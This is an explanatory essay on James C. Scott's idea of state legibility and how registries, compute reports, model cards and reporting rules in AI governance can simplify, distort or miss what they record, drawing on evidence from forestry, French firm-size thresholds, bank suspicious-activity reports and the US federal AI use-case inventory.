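# State Legibility and AI Oversight: What Registries, Compute Reports, Model Cards and Usage Records Show, Distort and Miss

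## State legibility and Scott's critique of it

State legibility is the degree to which distant officials can read, count and act on an activity because someone has recorded it in standard categories. A census makes a population legible, and a land register does the same for fields and houses. The term comes from the Yale political scientist James C. Scott (1936–2024). In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he asked why so many large schemes to improve people's lives had ended badly. Much of his answer was that states simplify what they record, and sometimes then remake land and people to fit the record.

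Governments that want to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) also have to begin with records, since most of what they need to know is inside companies and agencies. They rely mainly on four kinds. A register is an official list of AI systems, models or uses, with the same fields for each entry. A compute report gives the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, which officials use as a rough guide to what the model can do. A model card is a standard document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Usage records are logs or counts of who uses an AI system, and for what. Writers on AI policy have drawn on Scott's book both to argue for such records and to warn against them, depending largely on which part of the book they have in mind.

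### Forests, names and villages

Scott condensed the argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), the lead essay of a debate collected in *About this Issue* in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. His main example is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The princes who owned the forests wanted one number, the revenue they could take each year without depleting the timber. To get it, foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes, used the geometry of cones to estimate the timber in a tree of each class, and counted the trees of each class in a plot. With some assumptions about growth, they could then draw up tables and plan the cutting from them. The tables left out the leaves that villagers fed to their animals, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, the nuts, the kindling and the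 small game. They also left out the mosses, insects and birds, which brought the crown no money.

The foresters then planted woods that suited the tables, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age, in straight rows. This worked well for nearly a century. Yields were steady, costs were low, and German forestry became the model for the rest of the world. But the new woods depended on soil the old forest had built up, and growth declined once that soil was depleted. Disease and storms also did more damage to trees of a single kind and age. Scott's book quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott also points to the German word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", but this is weaker evidence because Germans in the 1980s used the word mostly for damage they blamed on air pollution. The delay is the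 more troubling part for anyone who judges a scheme by its own figures, because the foresters' figures would have shown a success for most of a century.

Tax collectors and recruiting officers used land maps and surnames to work out who owed what, and for which plot. A cadastral map, the kind tax offices use, shows each plot's boundaries and owner. In many villages, however, several households had claims on the same land. One might plow it, another might graze animals on the stubble after the harvest, and others might gather wood or fallen fruit. A map with one owner per plot cannot record these shared claims, and where a state enforced the map as law, people could lose them.

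Surnames have a similar history. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent family name, and their neighbors identified them by a given name and a nickname or father's name. When Florence tried in 1427 to record the names, wealth, land and ages of everyone under its rule, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott reads these figures as a sign of how far the state's administration reached. They may also partly reflect population density, since people in a crowded town need second names more than villagers do, even without a state survey. The Florentine survey failed, largely because people understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate. Later states had more success. In the United States, officials imposed English-style surnames on Native Americans while issuing property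 deeds, as part of an effort to seize most of the tribal lands.

The third case, Tanzania, is in the book. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, wanted to bring schools, clinics and clean water to rural people who lived in scattered homesteads, and to modernize their farming. Officials found these people hard to serve and supervise. Between 1973 and 1976 the government moved at least five million of them into planned villages, often by force, and placed many of the villages along main roads. The planners had no record of why people had lived where they did. Farmers had spread their plots over different soils to hedge against a bad year, and herders had moved with the seasons. The new villages often stood on poor or unfamiliar ground, and farmers who now lived a long walk from their fields could not guard their crops against animals and pests. Tanzania had to import a great deal of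 food from 1973 to 1975. Drought also struck in those years, so villagization cannot explain the whole shortage, but Scott gives good reasons to think it made the shortage worse.

### What Scott claimed, and what he did not

Readers often treat Scott's claims as one, although some are much stronger than others. The mildest is that every record, good or bad, simplifies. Scott admits in a note to his short account of the forests that he is simplifying too.

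Scott also claimed that a record can change the thing it describes once somebody acts on it. He called this "a kind of fiscal Heisenberg principle" and gave the example of a French tax on windows and doors, which began in the 1790s and lasted until 1917. Its designer must have reasoned that the number of openings in a house was a good proxy, or measurable substitute, for its size. An assessor could count the openings from the street. Peasants responded by building and altering houses to have as few openings as possible. The government could make up the lost revenue by raising the rate, but by Scott's account the dark, airless houses harmed the health of country people for more than a century. German foresters had replanted the woods themselves to fit their tables, whereas French taxpayers changed their houses in a way that nobody in the government wanted.

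Scott also argued that official plans depend, without acknowledging it, on *metis*, a Greek word he borrowed for practical, local knowledge that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. A harbor pilot who knows the currents of one port has it. Ordinary employees have it too, which is why a work-to-rule strike is effective. People who do only what the rulebook requires can bring an organization to a halt, because the rulebook doesn't contain everything the work takes. Planners who have no record of this knowledge see no reason to protect it, and it is lost when they move people or forbid the old practice. Scott did not regret every such loss, since few people need to know how to light a fire with flint once matches are cheap.

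Scott's strongest claim, and the one with the most conditions, was that disasters such as Soviet collectivization needed four things at once. The first is the administrative ordering of nature and society, by which he meant the maps, names and registers themselves. The second is what he called high modernism, an overconfident belief that experts can redesign society on scientific lines without much help from the people who live in it. The third is a state willing and able to force the design on people, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist, as often happens after a war, a revolution or a period of colonial rule.

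Every modern state meets the first condition, so evidence of simplification, or even of distortion, is not by itself evidence that a disaster is coming. Scott's own cases fit the scheme unevenly. States used a lot of force to impose surnames, but most people who have one would not call the general result a disaster. Scott thought villagization in Tanzania did less harm than might be expected from its design, because the state was fairly weak and unwilling to use Stalin's methods, and because peasants fled, smuggled and stalled. The forest, which Scott offered as a model of the process and a caution, is an odd fit because it has no civil society.

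Scott did not think states should stop keeping records. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for residents, but several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, so Scott points out that an ambulance dispatcher needs the name on state maps, Route 77, to know which road a crash is on. Revolutionary France replaced the medieval estates with a standard citizen who had equal rights. Scott called this a great emancipation, but it also made it possible for Napoleon to conscript soldiers for total war. The book also reproduces a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in 1941 to show where the city's Jews lived. Scott comments that the state could in principle have used the same knowledge to feed them as easily as to deport them.

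### The replies

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, answered Scott in *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010) with a story from the late Roman Empire. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landowners were hiring away soldiers the state had trained and paid for, and using them as enforcers on their estates. He threatened confiscation for anyone who still employed such soldiers after thirty days. Anoup, a tenant of one of these landowners, Flavius Apion, had borrowed 15 solidi (gold coins) and his cattle had died. He wrote to Apion to beg for mercy, calling himself a slave, though he was not one. Justinian could not see what went on in the countryside, and Apion, with his armed men, profited from that. DeLong replies "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the idea that local arrangements protect people from the state. He concludes that when society is illegible to the state, the state cannot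 curb bandits or local strongmen, but that a state that sees clearly may still do harm through terror or clumsiness.

One tenant's letter is weak evidence, and DeLong admits that nobody knows what Anoup thought. Apion had also headed Justinian's administration, so better records of the countryside might have gone straight to the man the emperor wanted to restrain, which helps neither side's argument much. Still, DeLong identifies a real gap in any reading of Scott that treats opacity as freedom. Scott had conceded some of this in his lead essay, where he notes that local elites kept their communities opaque to resist demands from above.

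Another contributor to the Cato Unbound debate, the economist Donald Boudreaux, asked his fellow libertarians why freedom and commerce did not flourish under premodern states if those states knew so little about their subjects. He noted that the American government created the Social Security number for its own purposes, but lenders now use it to judge strangers. Boudreaux suspected that private firms would have devised something similar in time, and said he did not know whether the benefit outweighed the costs of the system that came with it. Timothy B. Lee, who writes on technology policy, thought the discussion was overlooking the role of force. He said internet addresses are as standardized as anything in Scott's book, but people adopted them because they were useful, and a user could keep several identities or none. Lee also argued that competing standards allow people to find out which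 one discards the wrong information, which they cannot do when a state fixes the standard.

Scott accepted that standardization may bring large gains, and replied that coercion is a matter of degree. His scale ran from language, which academies try to control and mostly cannot, through English common law, to ethnic categories that a state invents. When the Dutch arrived in Batavia, on Java, they labeled a group of people "Chinese" who did not describe themselves that way, and gave them a separate zone with its own courts, schools, police and headmen. After about sixty years, the category had become an identity that people lived by.

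Markets simplify as well. Farrell (2010), in *Scott versus Hayek*, quotes Scott on the Chicago grain trade, which sorted a huge natural variety of crops into two or three grades so that they could travel in bulk. The title refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge spread among millions of people. DeLong had already complained in a 1999 review of Scott's book that Scott reached the conclusions of Hayek's Austrian school without enough acknowledgment. But the political theorist Jacob Levy (2010), in *Letters to the Editor*, points out a difference between Scott and Hayek. Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping society to make it easier to know, and for administrative purposes they often succeed. If Levy is right, a regulator may well get the information it asks for, and the harm will lie in what people changed to supply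 it.

The most practical reply to Scott is that people need to be legible to claim anything. Levy, though sympathetic to people who hide from the state, reminds libertarians that the state in John Locke's theory, which exists to protect property, is one "with excellent maps", since it could not settle land disputes without them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) makes the point in more detail in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. A person ordinarily has to sue under a registered name, and a court often decides whether it has power over a defendant by looking at the registered home address. A company can sue and be sued because it has given the state the name of an agent and an address for legal papers. Banks lend against land because an official register shows who owns it. Welfare also depends on records, and Scott himself wrote that paying benefits to people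 with a particular disability requires the same kind of mapping as keeping watch on political enemies. Rights therefore depend on some record, but this argument does not answer the harder questions of how detailed the record should be and who should be able to see it.

### Two uses of Scott in AI governance

Hadfield argues that AI law lacks legibility and should have established it first. She cites Scott for the view that the modern state depends on legibility, and lists things governments already register, including cars, pesticides, medical devices and individual securities offerings. She finds it striking that the United States has no registration regime specifically for AI. In her view, this may not have mattered before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because most AI systems were narrow tools inside the products or processes of a known business, such as a bank that scores loan applicants.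 She argues that the new models can do almost anything, so a regulator cannot oversee them simply by overseeing particular products. Nobody fully understands how they work, and companies build them under trade secrecy, whereas a regulator can buy a car and crash it. She therefore proposes a national register of the most advanced models, so that the government can see what exists before anyone settles how dangerous it is.

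Hadfield's discussion of registration uses only part of Scott's argument. She recounts the maps and the surnames, and mentions that colonial powers imposed names to rationalize their administration, but omits the dying forests and the Tanzanian villages. Under her proposal, developers would disclose what they have built but would not have to build it differently, so the register stops short of the step at which Scott's cases go wrong. But she intends later regulation to build on the information the register collects, and at that stage any information its fields had left out would matter a good deal.

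Critics of software and AI start from Scott's example of the forests. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that software now performs the simplifications Scott described, faster and almost everywhere. It adds that with AI, people also hand over the making of categories, so the world may become legible to a machine but not to the person nominally in charge. The essay grants that the age of systems and written rules was largely an improvement on what came before. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which only 13 percent of Facebook users felt that the company's advertising categories described them very accurately, and 46 percent said somewhat accurately. Another 27 percent felt misrepresented, and 11 percent had no category at all. These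 figures concern a company's view of its users and are not direct evidence about a government's view of AI, where those under observation include some of the richest firms in the world. Research on public registers of government AI brings the warning closer to AI oversight, describing a "legibility trap".

Hadfield and the critics can both be right. Her argument relies only on the premise that a state cannot govern what it cannot see, while theirs relies on simplification and the loss of metis, which can both happen without a disaster. A register of AI models is unlikely to cause a disaster of the kind Scott describes, at least in a democracy, because AI companies can hire lawyers and lobbyists to resist the state. Scott's condition of a civil society too weak to resist fits better where a government agency uses AI to make decisions about people who have little means to object.

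The problems that carry over to AI companies are more modest and probably more common. A developer may adjust its work to suit what is counted, as French peasants did with their windows, and much of what matters about a model may never be reported. Hadfield herself writes that, to a large extent, the only people who might know these models' effects are inside the companies and bound to secrecy. They could write down some of what they know if the law required it, but some of it is surely metis, such as an engineer's sense of when not to trust a good test result.

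Scott uses the film *Witness* to illustrate how an official without independent records depends on local people. A detective looks for a boy in an Amish community, where there are no telephone directories and many families share a few surnames. He gets nowhere until the boy's mother helps him. Scott remarks that a local guide can easily manipulate an outsider who has no independent source of information. In AI oversight, the guide is usually the developer, who fills in the form and has a stake in the outcome.

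## How reporting rules change what they report

A developer with a stake in the outcome can leave awkward facts off a form, rearrange its work to produce better answers, or change the answers without changing the work. All records are incomplete, but an official who knows roughly what is missing can allow for it. That is much harder when people are responding to the record, because the figures may improve while what they measure stays the same or gets worse. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, in studies of schools, police forces, small firms and banks, and it points to five separate responses to reporting rules.

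### Effort moves to the recorded work

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it to control something. People now usually quote Goodhart's law more loosely, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim about social statistics in a paper reprinted as Campbell (2011). He thought that the more heavily officials use a number in their decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more its use will corrupt the activity it describes.

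His police example shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which was hard to check because nobody else recorded complaints. They could also bargain with a burglar caught in the act, who might get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Withholding complaints distorted only the statistic, but the bargains also changed who went to prison and for how long.

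Campbell gave similar examples from other public services. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, they hurried through interviews. When it judged them by job placements, they concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. A school program in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell fairly described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". It shows that people adjust their work to the measure, but gives little idea of how often or how much.

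The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out why an employer might sensibly leave a good measurement unused. In their model, a worker divides an amount of effort t among several tasks, at a personal cost C(t). The employer gets a benefit B(t) but sees only noisy signals of what the worker did, and for some tasks there may be no signal at all. The employer pays a flat sum plus a rate α for each signal, and the worker chooses the division of effort that brings in the most pay after subtracting C(t). Knowing this, the employer looks for the rates that maximize

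B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα.

The last term is the cost of making the worker bear the risk from noisy signals, where r is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ is the noise. Much depends on the assumption that C rises only with total effort, so that all the tasks draw on the same hours. If the employer can measure one task and not another, extra pay for the measured task leads the worker to spend less time on the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the best rate for the measured task can be zero, however accurate its signal. The paper's example is a proposal to pay teachers by test scores, which critics said would leave pupils with less curiosity, creative thinking and practice in writing. The result also assumes that people will willingly do some work for a flat wage, since paying no bonus would be a poor plan if they did nothing without one.

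An invented example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose an engineer divides 100 hours between documented work, a, and undocumented work, b, and the value of the result is √(ab), so that either kind of work is worth little without the other. With 50 hours on each, the value is √(50 × 50) = 50. A new rule then makes documented hours count toward something the engineer cares about, and the engineer shifts to 90 documented hours and 10 undocumented. The recorded figure rises by 80 percent, from 50 to 90, while the value falls to √(90 × 10) = 30. At the new proportions, the engineer would have to work about 167 hours to produce the original value.

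The effect of the shift depends on its starting point as well as its direction. If the engineer had been spending 10 hours on documented work and 90 on the rest, the value would also have been 30, and a rule that moved the split to 50 and 50 would have raised it to 50. Regulators often introduce reporting because they suspect this kind of neglect, for instance that a company is skipping tests, and in those cases they want effort to shift. The example also assumes that something depends on the reported figure. Campbell noted that people distrusted Chicago's voting returns despite elaborate safeguards but trusted its census figures, which had few. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

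Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The employer can then reward the first by results and pay the second a flat wage, and neither has a reason to neglect part of the job. This doesn't help when the same person has to do both kinds of work, such as a teacher who has to explain fractions and also notice when a child has stopped trying.

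### Bunching below a threshold

Many rules apply only above some size, which gives people a reason to stay just under it. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees has had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of the payroll, as well as a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied this threshold using tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly those of about 200,000 manufacturing firms. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a smooth curve. The French curve has a bulge that ends at 49 employees, then drops sharply and continues smoothly at a lower level. Of firms with exactly 49 employees, 12 percent had the same number the following year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and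 2 percent of firms with 52.

Garicano and colleagues used the shape of this curve to estimate the cost of the rules. They assumed that better managers run larger firms, and that each manager compares the profit from stopping at 49 employees with that from growing and taking on the new duties. A manager who would have chosen 51 employees without the rules loses little by stopping at 49, but one who would have chosen 200 would lose a great deal, so grows anyway. Somewhere between them is a manager for whom both options are equally profitable, and the size that manager would choose above the threshold indicates how much the duties cost. The economists estimated this size at about 59 employees and the cost as equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages had been free to fall.

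These large numbers come from a tax form, which Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) checked against payroll records in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. Employers declare their headcount on the tax form, and a mistake carries no tax penalty. Payroll records are much harder to falsify, because employers owe social security contributions on every worker and face heavy fines for errors. When the researchers recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their headcount rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

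Employers gained from under-reporting. The legal headcount is complicated to work out, and a trade union looking for firms without a works council could usually see only the declared number. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual size passed 49. They did not find that firms held back their growth to make the declared number plausible, since firms that under-reported grew about as fast afterward as similar firms that did not.

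Garicano and colleagues had also found a weaker jump in payroll data, and they reported that their cost estimate held up because it depends mainly on the lower curve for larger firms, not on the spike. That is a reasonable defense of their method, but it does not support the usual interpretation of the spike, that thousands of firms refused to hire a fiftieth worker. The payroll comparison is more convincing on that point because it matches the definitions exactly. Most of the bunching seems to have been in reported headcounts rather than actual ones, and an estimate that assumes firms above the line obeyed the rules will be unreliable if many of them did not.

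The French window tax changed the houses themselves because an assessor could count windows from outside, but nobody could count a firm's employees that way. The easier a number is for officials to check, the more likely people are to change the activity it measures rather than misreport it. People can also stay under a reporting threshold by splitting one large thing into several small ones. American banks must file a report on any cash transaction over $10,000, so money launderers break large deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as smurfing. Some AI rules set a similar threshold for developers, based on training compute.

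### Displacement to unrecorded channels

When recording has consequences, some people will move their activity to a channel without a record. Those with the most to hide have the most reason to move, so their departure is likely to distort the statistics more than the loss of a random sample would.

Suppose people use a service 1,000 times in a month and 50 of these uses, or 5 percent, are harmful. The operator then starts keeping records. Of the 950 harmless uses, 95 move elsewhere because the users dislike being watched, and 30 of the 50 harmful uses move too. The record now covers 875 uses, 20 of them harmful. The harmful share in the record has fallen from 5 percent to 2.3 percent, although there are still 50 harmful uses in total. Of the 125 uses outside the record, 30, or 24 percent, are harmful.

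An official who saw only the record would report that the harmful share had more than halved. But the record would look the same if those 125 uses had stopped altogether, in which case the policy would have prevented 30 harmful uses but also 95 harmless ones. The record alone therefore can't distinguish displacement from deterrence. If the uses were displaced, an inspector who picks an unrecorded use at random is about ten times as likely to find harm as one who picks a recorded use, although the inspector may have no way to find the unrecorded ones.

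The whole effect comes from the unequal rates of departure, which in the example are 10 percent for harmless uses and 60 percent for harmful ones. Had 10 percent of each group left, the harmful share would have stayed at 5 percent in both places. Measured evidence on departure rates is scarce because people who leave stop producing data. The French firms offer a partial substitute, since payroll records still showed their actual size when they under-declared it on the tax form. Askenazy and colleagues compared firms that had 50 to 55 employees but declared fewer than 50 with firms in the same range that declared 50 or more. The under-reporters were smaller and less likely to have passed the threshold before. They had weaker economic performance but stronger financial performance, and many of these differences already existed five to ten years earlier. However, the comparison does not cover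 harm, and the firms had only misstated their size, without moving any activity.

Money laundering is a closer parallel, but it has been measured less. Criminals can use informal networks such as hawala, in which brokers in different places settle accounts between themselves, usually without a proper paper trail. Many migrants use the same networks to send money home, so the existence of these networks alone doesn't show how much crime moved into them in response to bank reporting.

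### Defensive reporting

A regulator can also receive too many reports. Since 1996, American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. The authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn the rule and stay just within it. But banks face penalties for failing to report and none for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models how a cautious bank responds to these incentives.

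In his model, the bank sees a sign that a transaction is either suspicious or ordinary, and the sign is sometimes wrong. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form cannot convey how worried the bank was. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the sign is right nine times in ten. Then 108 transactions will look suspicious, of which 9 are laundering, and 892 will look ordinary, of which 1 is. If the bank reports only the suspicious-looking ones, an investigator who opens a report has an 8.3 percent chance of finding laundering. If it reports everything, the chance is 1 percent, the same as picking transactions at random.

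The bank will report everything if the fine is high enough. Suppose each report costs the bank $50 and the government would uncover one in ten of the laundering cases the bank failed to report. The expected fine for not reporting an ordinary-looking transaction is then 1/892 × 1/10 of the full fine. Once the full fine is above about $446,000, the expected fine is more than $50, and reporting the transaction is cheaper than not reporting it. These figures are invented, but the formula comes from the model. Oddly, it implies that if laundering becomes more harmful and the government investigates harder, the fine should go down, because the bank is already more afraid of being caught. Takáts also proposed charging banks a fee for each report, since every weak report makes the strong ones harder to find.

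American figures from the time fitted this account. FinCEN's own fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed fairly steady. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were.

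These national trends are suggestive, but they do not test the explanation. Prosecutions began to fall before the Patriot Act of 2001 and before FinCEN levied its first fines, so the steepest increase in pressure came too late to have started the decline. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and a report can help an investigation that ends in a charge for some other crime. Gao (2022) gives later totals of about 840,000 reports in 2014 and more than 1.1 million in 2019, but better detection could explain the rise as easily as panic could.

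Comparisons between countries and between banks are more useful here. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) examines the United States and Europe after governments replaced fixed reporting rules and asked banks to judge the risk, partly to receive fewer reports. In most countries the number of reports rose and their quality fell. In the Netherlands the number fell and the quality improved, which Unger and van Waarden attribute to differences in legal institutions and legal culture. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that were not inspected over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality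 reports.

The Italian study has the strongest design of these, and it counts against any general rule that pressure produces useless reports. But an inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine only for missed cases gives the bank a reason to report anything it might later regret omitting. Takáts's model is about that one-sided penalty, and AI incident reporting could have the same problem if developers were penalized only for the incidents they left out.

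### Reasons that outsiders can follow

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that demands for openness can make people less honest, because those who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this understates the damage. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, he argues that experts may stop doing what they think best, rather than doing it and inventing an acceptable reason afterward, as in O'Neill's account.

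Nguyen starts from the fact that openness to the public requires experts to justify themselves to people outside their field. Outsiders can't assess many of the experts' actual reasons, either because weighing them takes training or because the experts can't fully put them into words. A good pediatrician, for example, can see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill from its color, movement and eye contact. The demand for a reason that anyone could check therefore pushes experts toward simpler reasons, and then toward actions those reasons can support. This resembles Scott's account of metis, or practical knowledge, but in Scott's cases officials destroyed knowledge they had never recorded, while Nguyen's experts still have theirs and hold back from using it.

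Nguyen describes how the pressure grows as oversight tightens. If nobody else can check the facts, a doctor can act on instinct and write down whatever fits the official criteria. If outsiders can check them independently, the doctor has to choose a treatment that has some acceptable justification, but can still use professional judgment to choose among those that do. Finally, experts may adopt the public measure as their own goal. When *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking law schools, administrators at first weighed their rank against other goals, according to research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Within about a decade, most seemed to treat rank as the main goal.

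For more than a century, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers planned its projects without cost-benefit analysis, weighing considerations that it described in words. It turned to cost-benefit figures after members of Congress kept accusing it of favoring some districts over others. The historian Theodore Porter found that Congress trusted the figures because outsiders could audit them. In its reports on human trafficking, the State Department judges countries partly by arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so it may appear to be failing.

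Outsiders who suspect experts of corruption are sometimes right. Congress suspected the National Endowment for the Arts of nepotism, and asked why the plays it funded did so badly at the box office. Ticket sales are a poor measure of artistic merit, but a committee that gives grants to its friends can also say that only experts would understand its choices. Nguyen acknowledges that outsiders find it very hard to tell corruption from the pursuit of subtle goals, and he expects only "painful compromise". Expert inspectors can follow more of the reasoning than the public can, but the public then has to decide whether to trust the inspectors.

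The strength of the argument therefore depends on the field. It is weak where outsiders can recognize success, as they can with a bridge that stays up. It is also weak where the experts lack some of the relevant expertise. Nguyen's example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and knowing about machine learning gave them no special authority to do so. The argument is stronger for tacit judgments, such as an engineer's doubts about a good test result. Even there, the evidence consists of historical cases. They show that experts changed how they justified decisions, and often how they made them, but they include no comparison of the quality of the decisions before and after.

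### Telling distortion from incompleteness

The French tax form shows the difference between a record that is merely inaccurate and one that is distorted by incentives. At every size between 30 and 70 employees, only 10 to 20 percent of firms declared the same headcount as their payroll records. Employers were careless or unsure how to count, so the form would have been inaccurate even if nothing had depended on it. But carelessness doesn't explain why under-reporting rose suddenly at exactly 50 employees. A test for distortion needs a change in reporting at the point where people gain or lose by what is recorded, and a second source that they cannot easily adjust.

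A second measure that carries no reward or penalty can help show whether a reporting rule has shifted people's effort. If pupils improve on the test that determines their teachers' pay but on no other test of the same subject, the teaching has probably narrowed. A rise in recorded work isn't enough to show a shift, because people may only have started writing down what they always did. Sparse records of a task aren't enough either, unless people also do less of it than they did before the rule.

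Bunching is easier to see, and the evidence is strongest when the threshold changes and the cluster moves with it. Finding out whether people changed the activity or only the number they reported requires an independent measure of the activity. Odd gaps can also have innocent causes. French firms that declared exactly 50 employees were less likely to have a works council than those that declared 51, possibly because some managers and staff thought the duties began at 51.

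Showing displacement requires an estimate of total activity from outside the record, such as a user survey or sales figures. If the recorded number falls when recording begins but the total does not, people have moved their activity outside the record, whereas if both fall, some have stopped. Activity that was never in the record is a gap in coverage, and is evidence of displacement only if it grows when recording starts. To show selection as well, a researcher would need to know what kind of activity left, which usually means finding some of it.

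When people report defensively, officials should count the useful reports as well as the total. If the total doubles and the number of useful reports rises by half, the average report is worse, but officials learn more, provided they have the staff to sort through them all. Two signs that excess reports are hiding useful ones are that officials find fewer useful leads as reports multiply, and that weak reports are concentrated among those with the most to fear from a penalty. Any comparison of leads over time has to account for changes in the number of investigators, because a short-staffed office will also find fewer.

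Changes in expert judgment are the hardest to detect. A short or bland explanation may leave things out even when the expert would have made the same decision in private. A doctor who reduces long reasoning to one line, for example, has kept an incomplete record. If the doctor also orders a different treatment because it is easier to write up, the patient's care has changed, though the file may look better than before. To show that a duty to explain distorts decisions, a researcher would have to compare decisions on similar cases with and without that duty, and ask independent specialists which were better.

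## Public registers of government AI

In a public register of government AI, agencies describe the systems they use, plan to use or have recently stopped using. The officials who fill it in work for the government that asks the questions, but they still have a stake in the answers because some answers bring extra duties. The best evidence of this comes from the US federal inventory, because researchers have compared its annual editions entry by entry.

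### How an agency makes an entry

A 2020 executive order and a later statute, the Advancing American AI Act, require the inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, writes the questions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their entries and until January 28, 2026 to publish them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to take part, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic research.

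An agency first decides what counts as one use. OMB defines a use case as the "specific scenario" in which AI serves an agency's mission, which agencies can interpret differently. The Justice Department has two entries named Thomson Reuters CLEAR, one for each of two bureaus, where another department might have written a single entry. Agencies don't have to write separate entries for 20 common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents, summarizing reports, generating code and unlocking phones by face recognition, unless the use is high-impact. They list these common uses on a separate form. Each line of the US International Trade Commission's version, *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), has a yes or no, a product name and a rough number of licenses, such as 1–100.

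The agency then classifies the use by stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired) and by impact. OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025) defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Human oversight of the decision does not by itself exempt a use. Certain categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, but an official can explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use is not. This is self-classification, meaning that the reporting party chooses the category for its own system. The agency must publish a summary of its decision, and OMB can request the full document.

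The classification determines how much the agency has to report. For most entries, the agency reports what problem the AI addresses, what it produces and where it came from. For uses that are both deployed and high-impact, it also answers nine questions about testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and consultation. The memo gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put these safeguards into practice for such uses or stop using the AI, with an exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration. An official can therefore remove both the questions and the duties by changing "deployed" to "pilot" or "high-impact" to "not high-impact", though the new label will sometimes be more accurate.

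### Three editions compared

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed the same uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. A palimpsest is a manuscript scraped clean and written over, with traces of the old text remaining. The comparison was laborious because the entries have no lasting ID numbers. The 2024 file had no ID column, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and 704 entries in 2025 had no ID at all. OMB's guidance allows agencies to delete the column from their public files.

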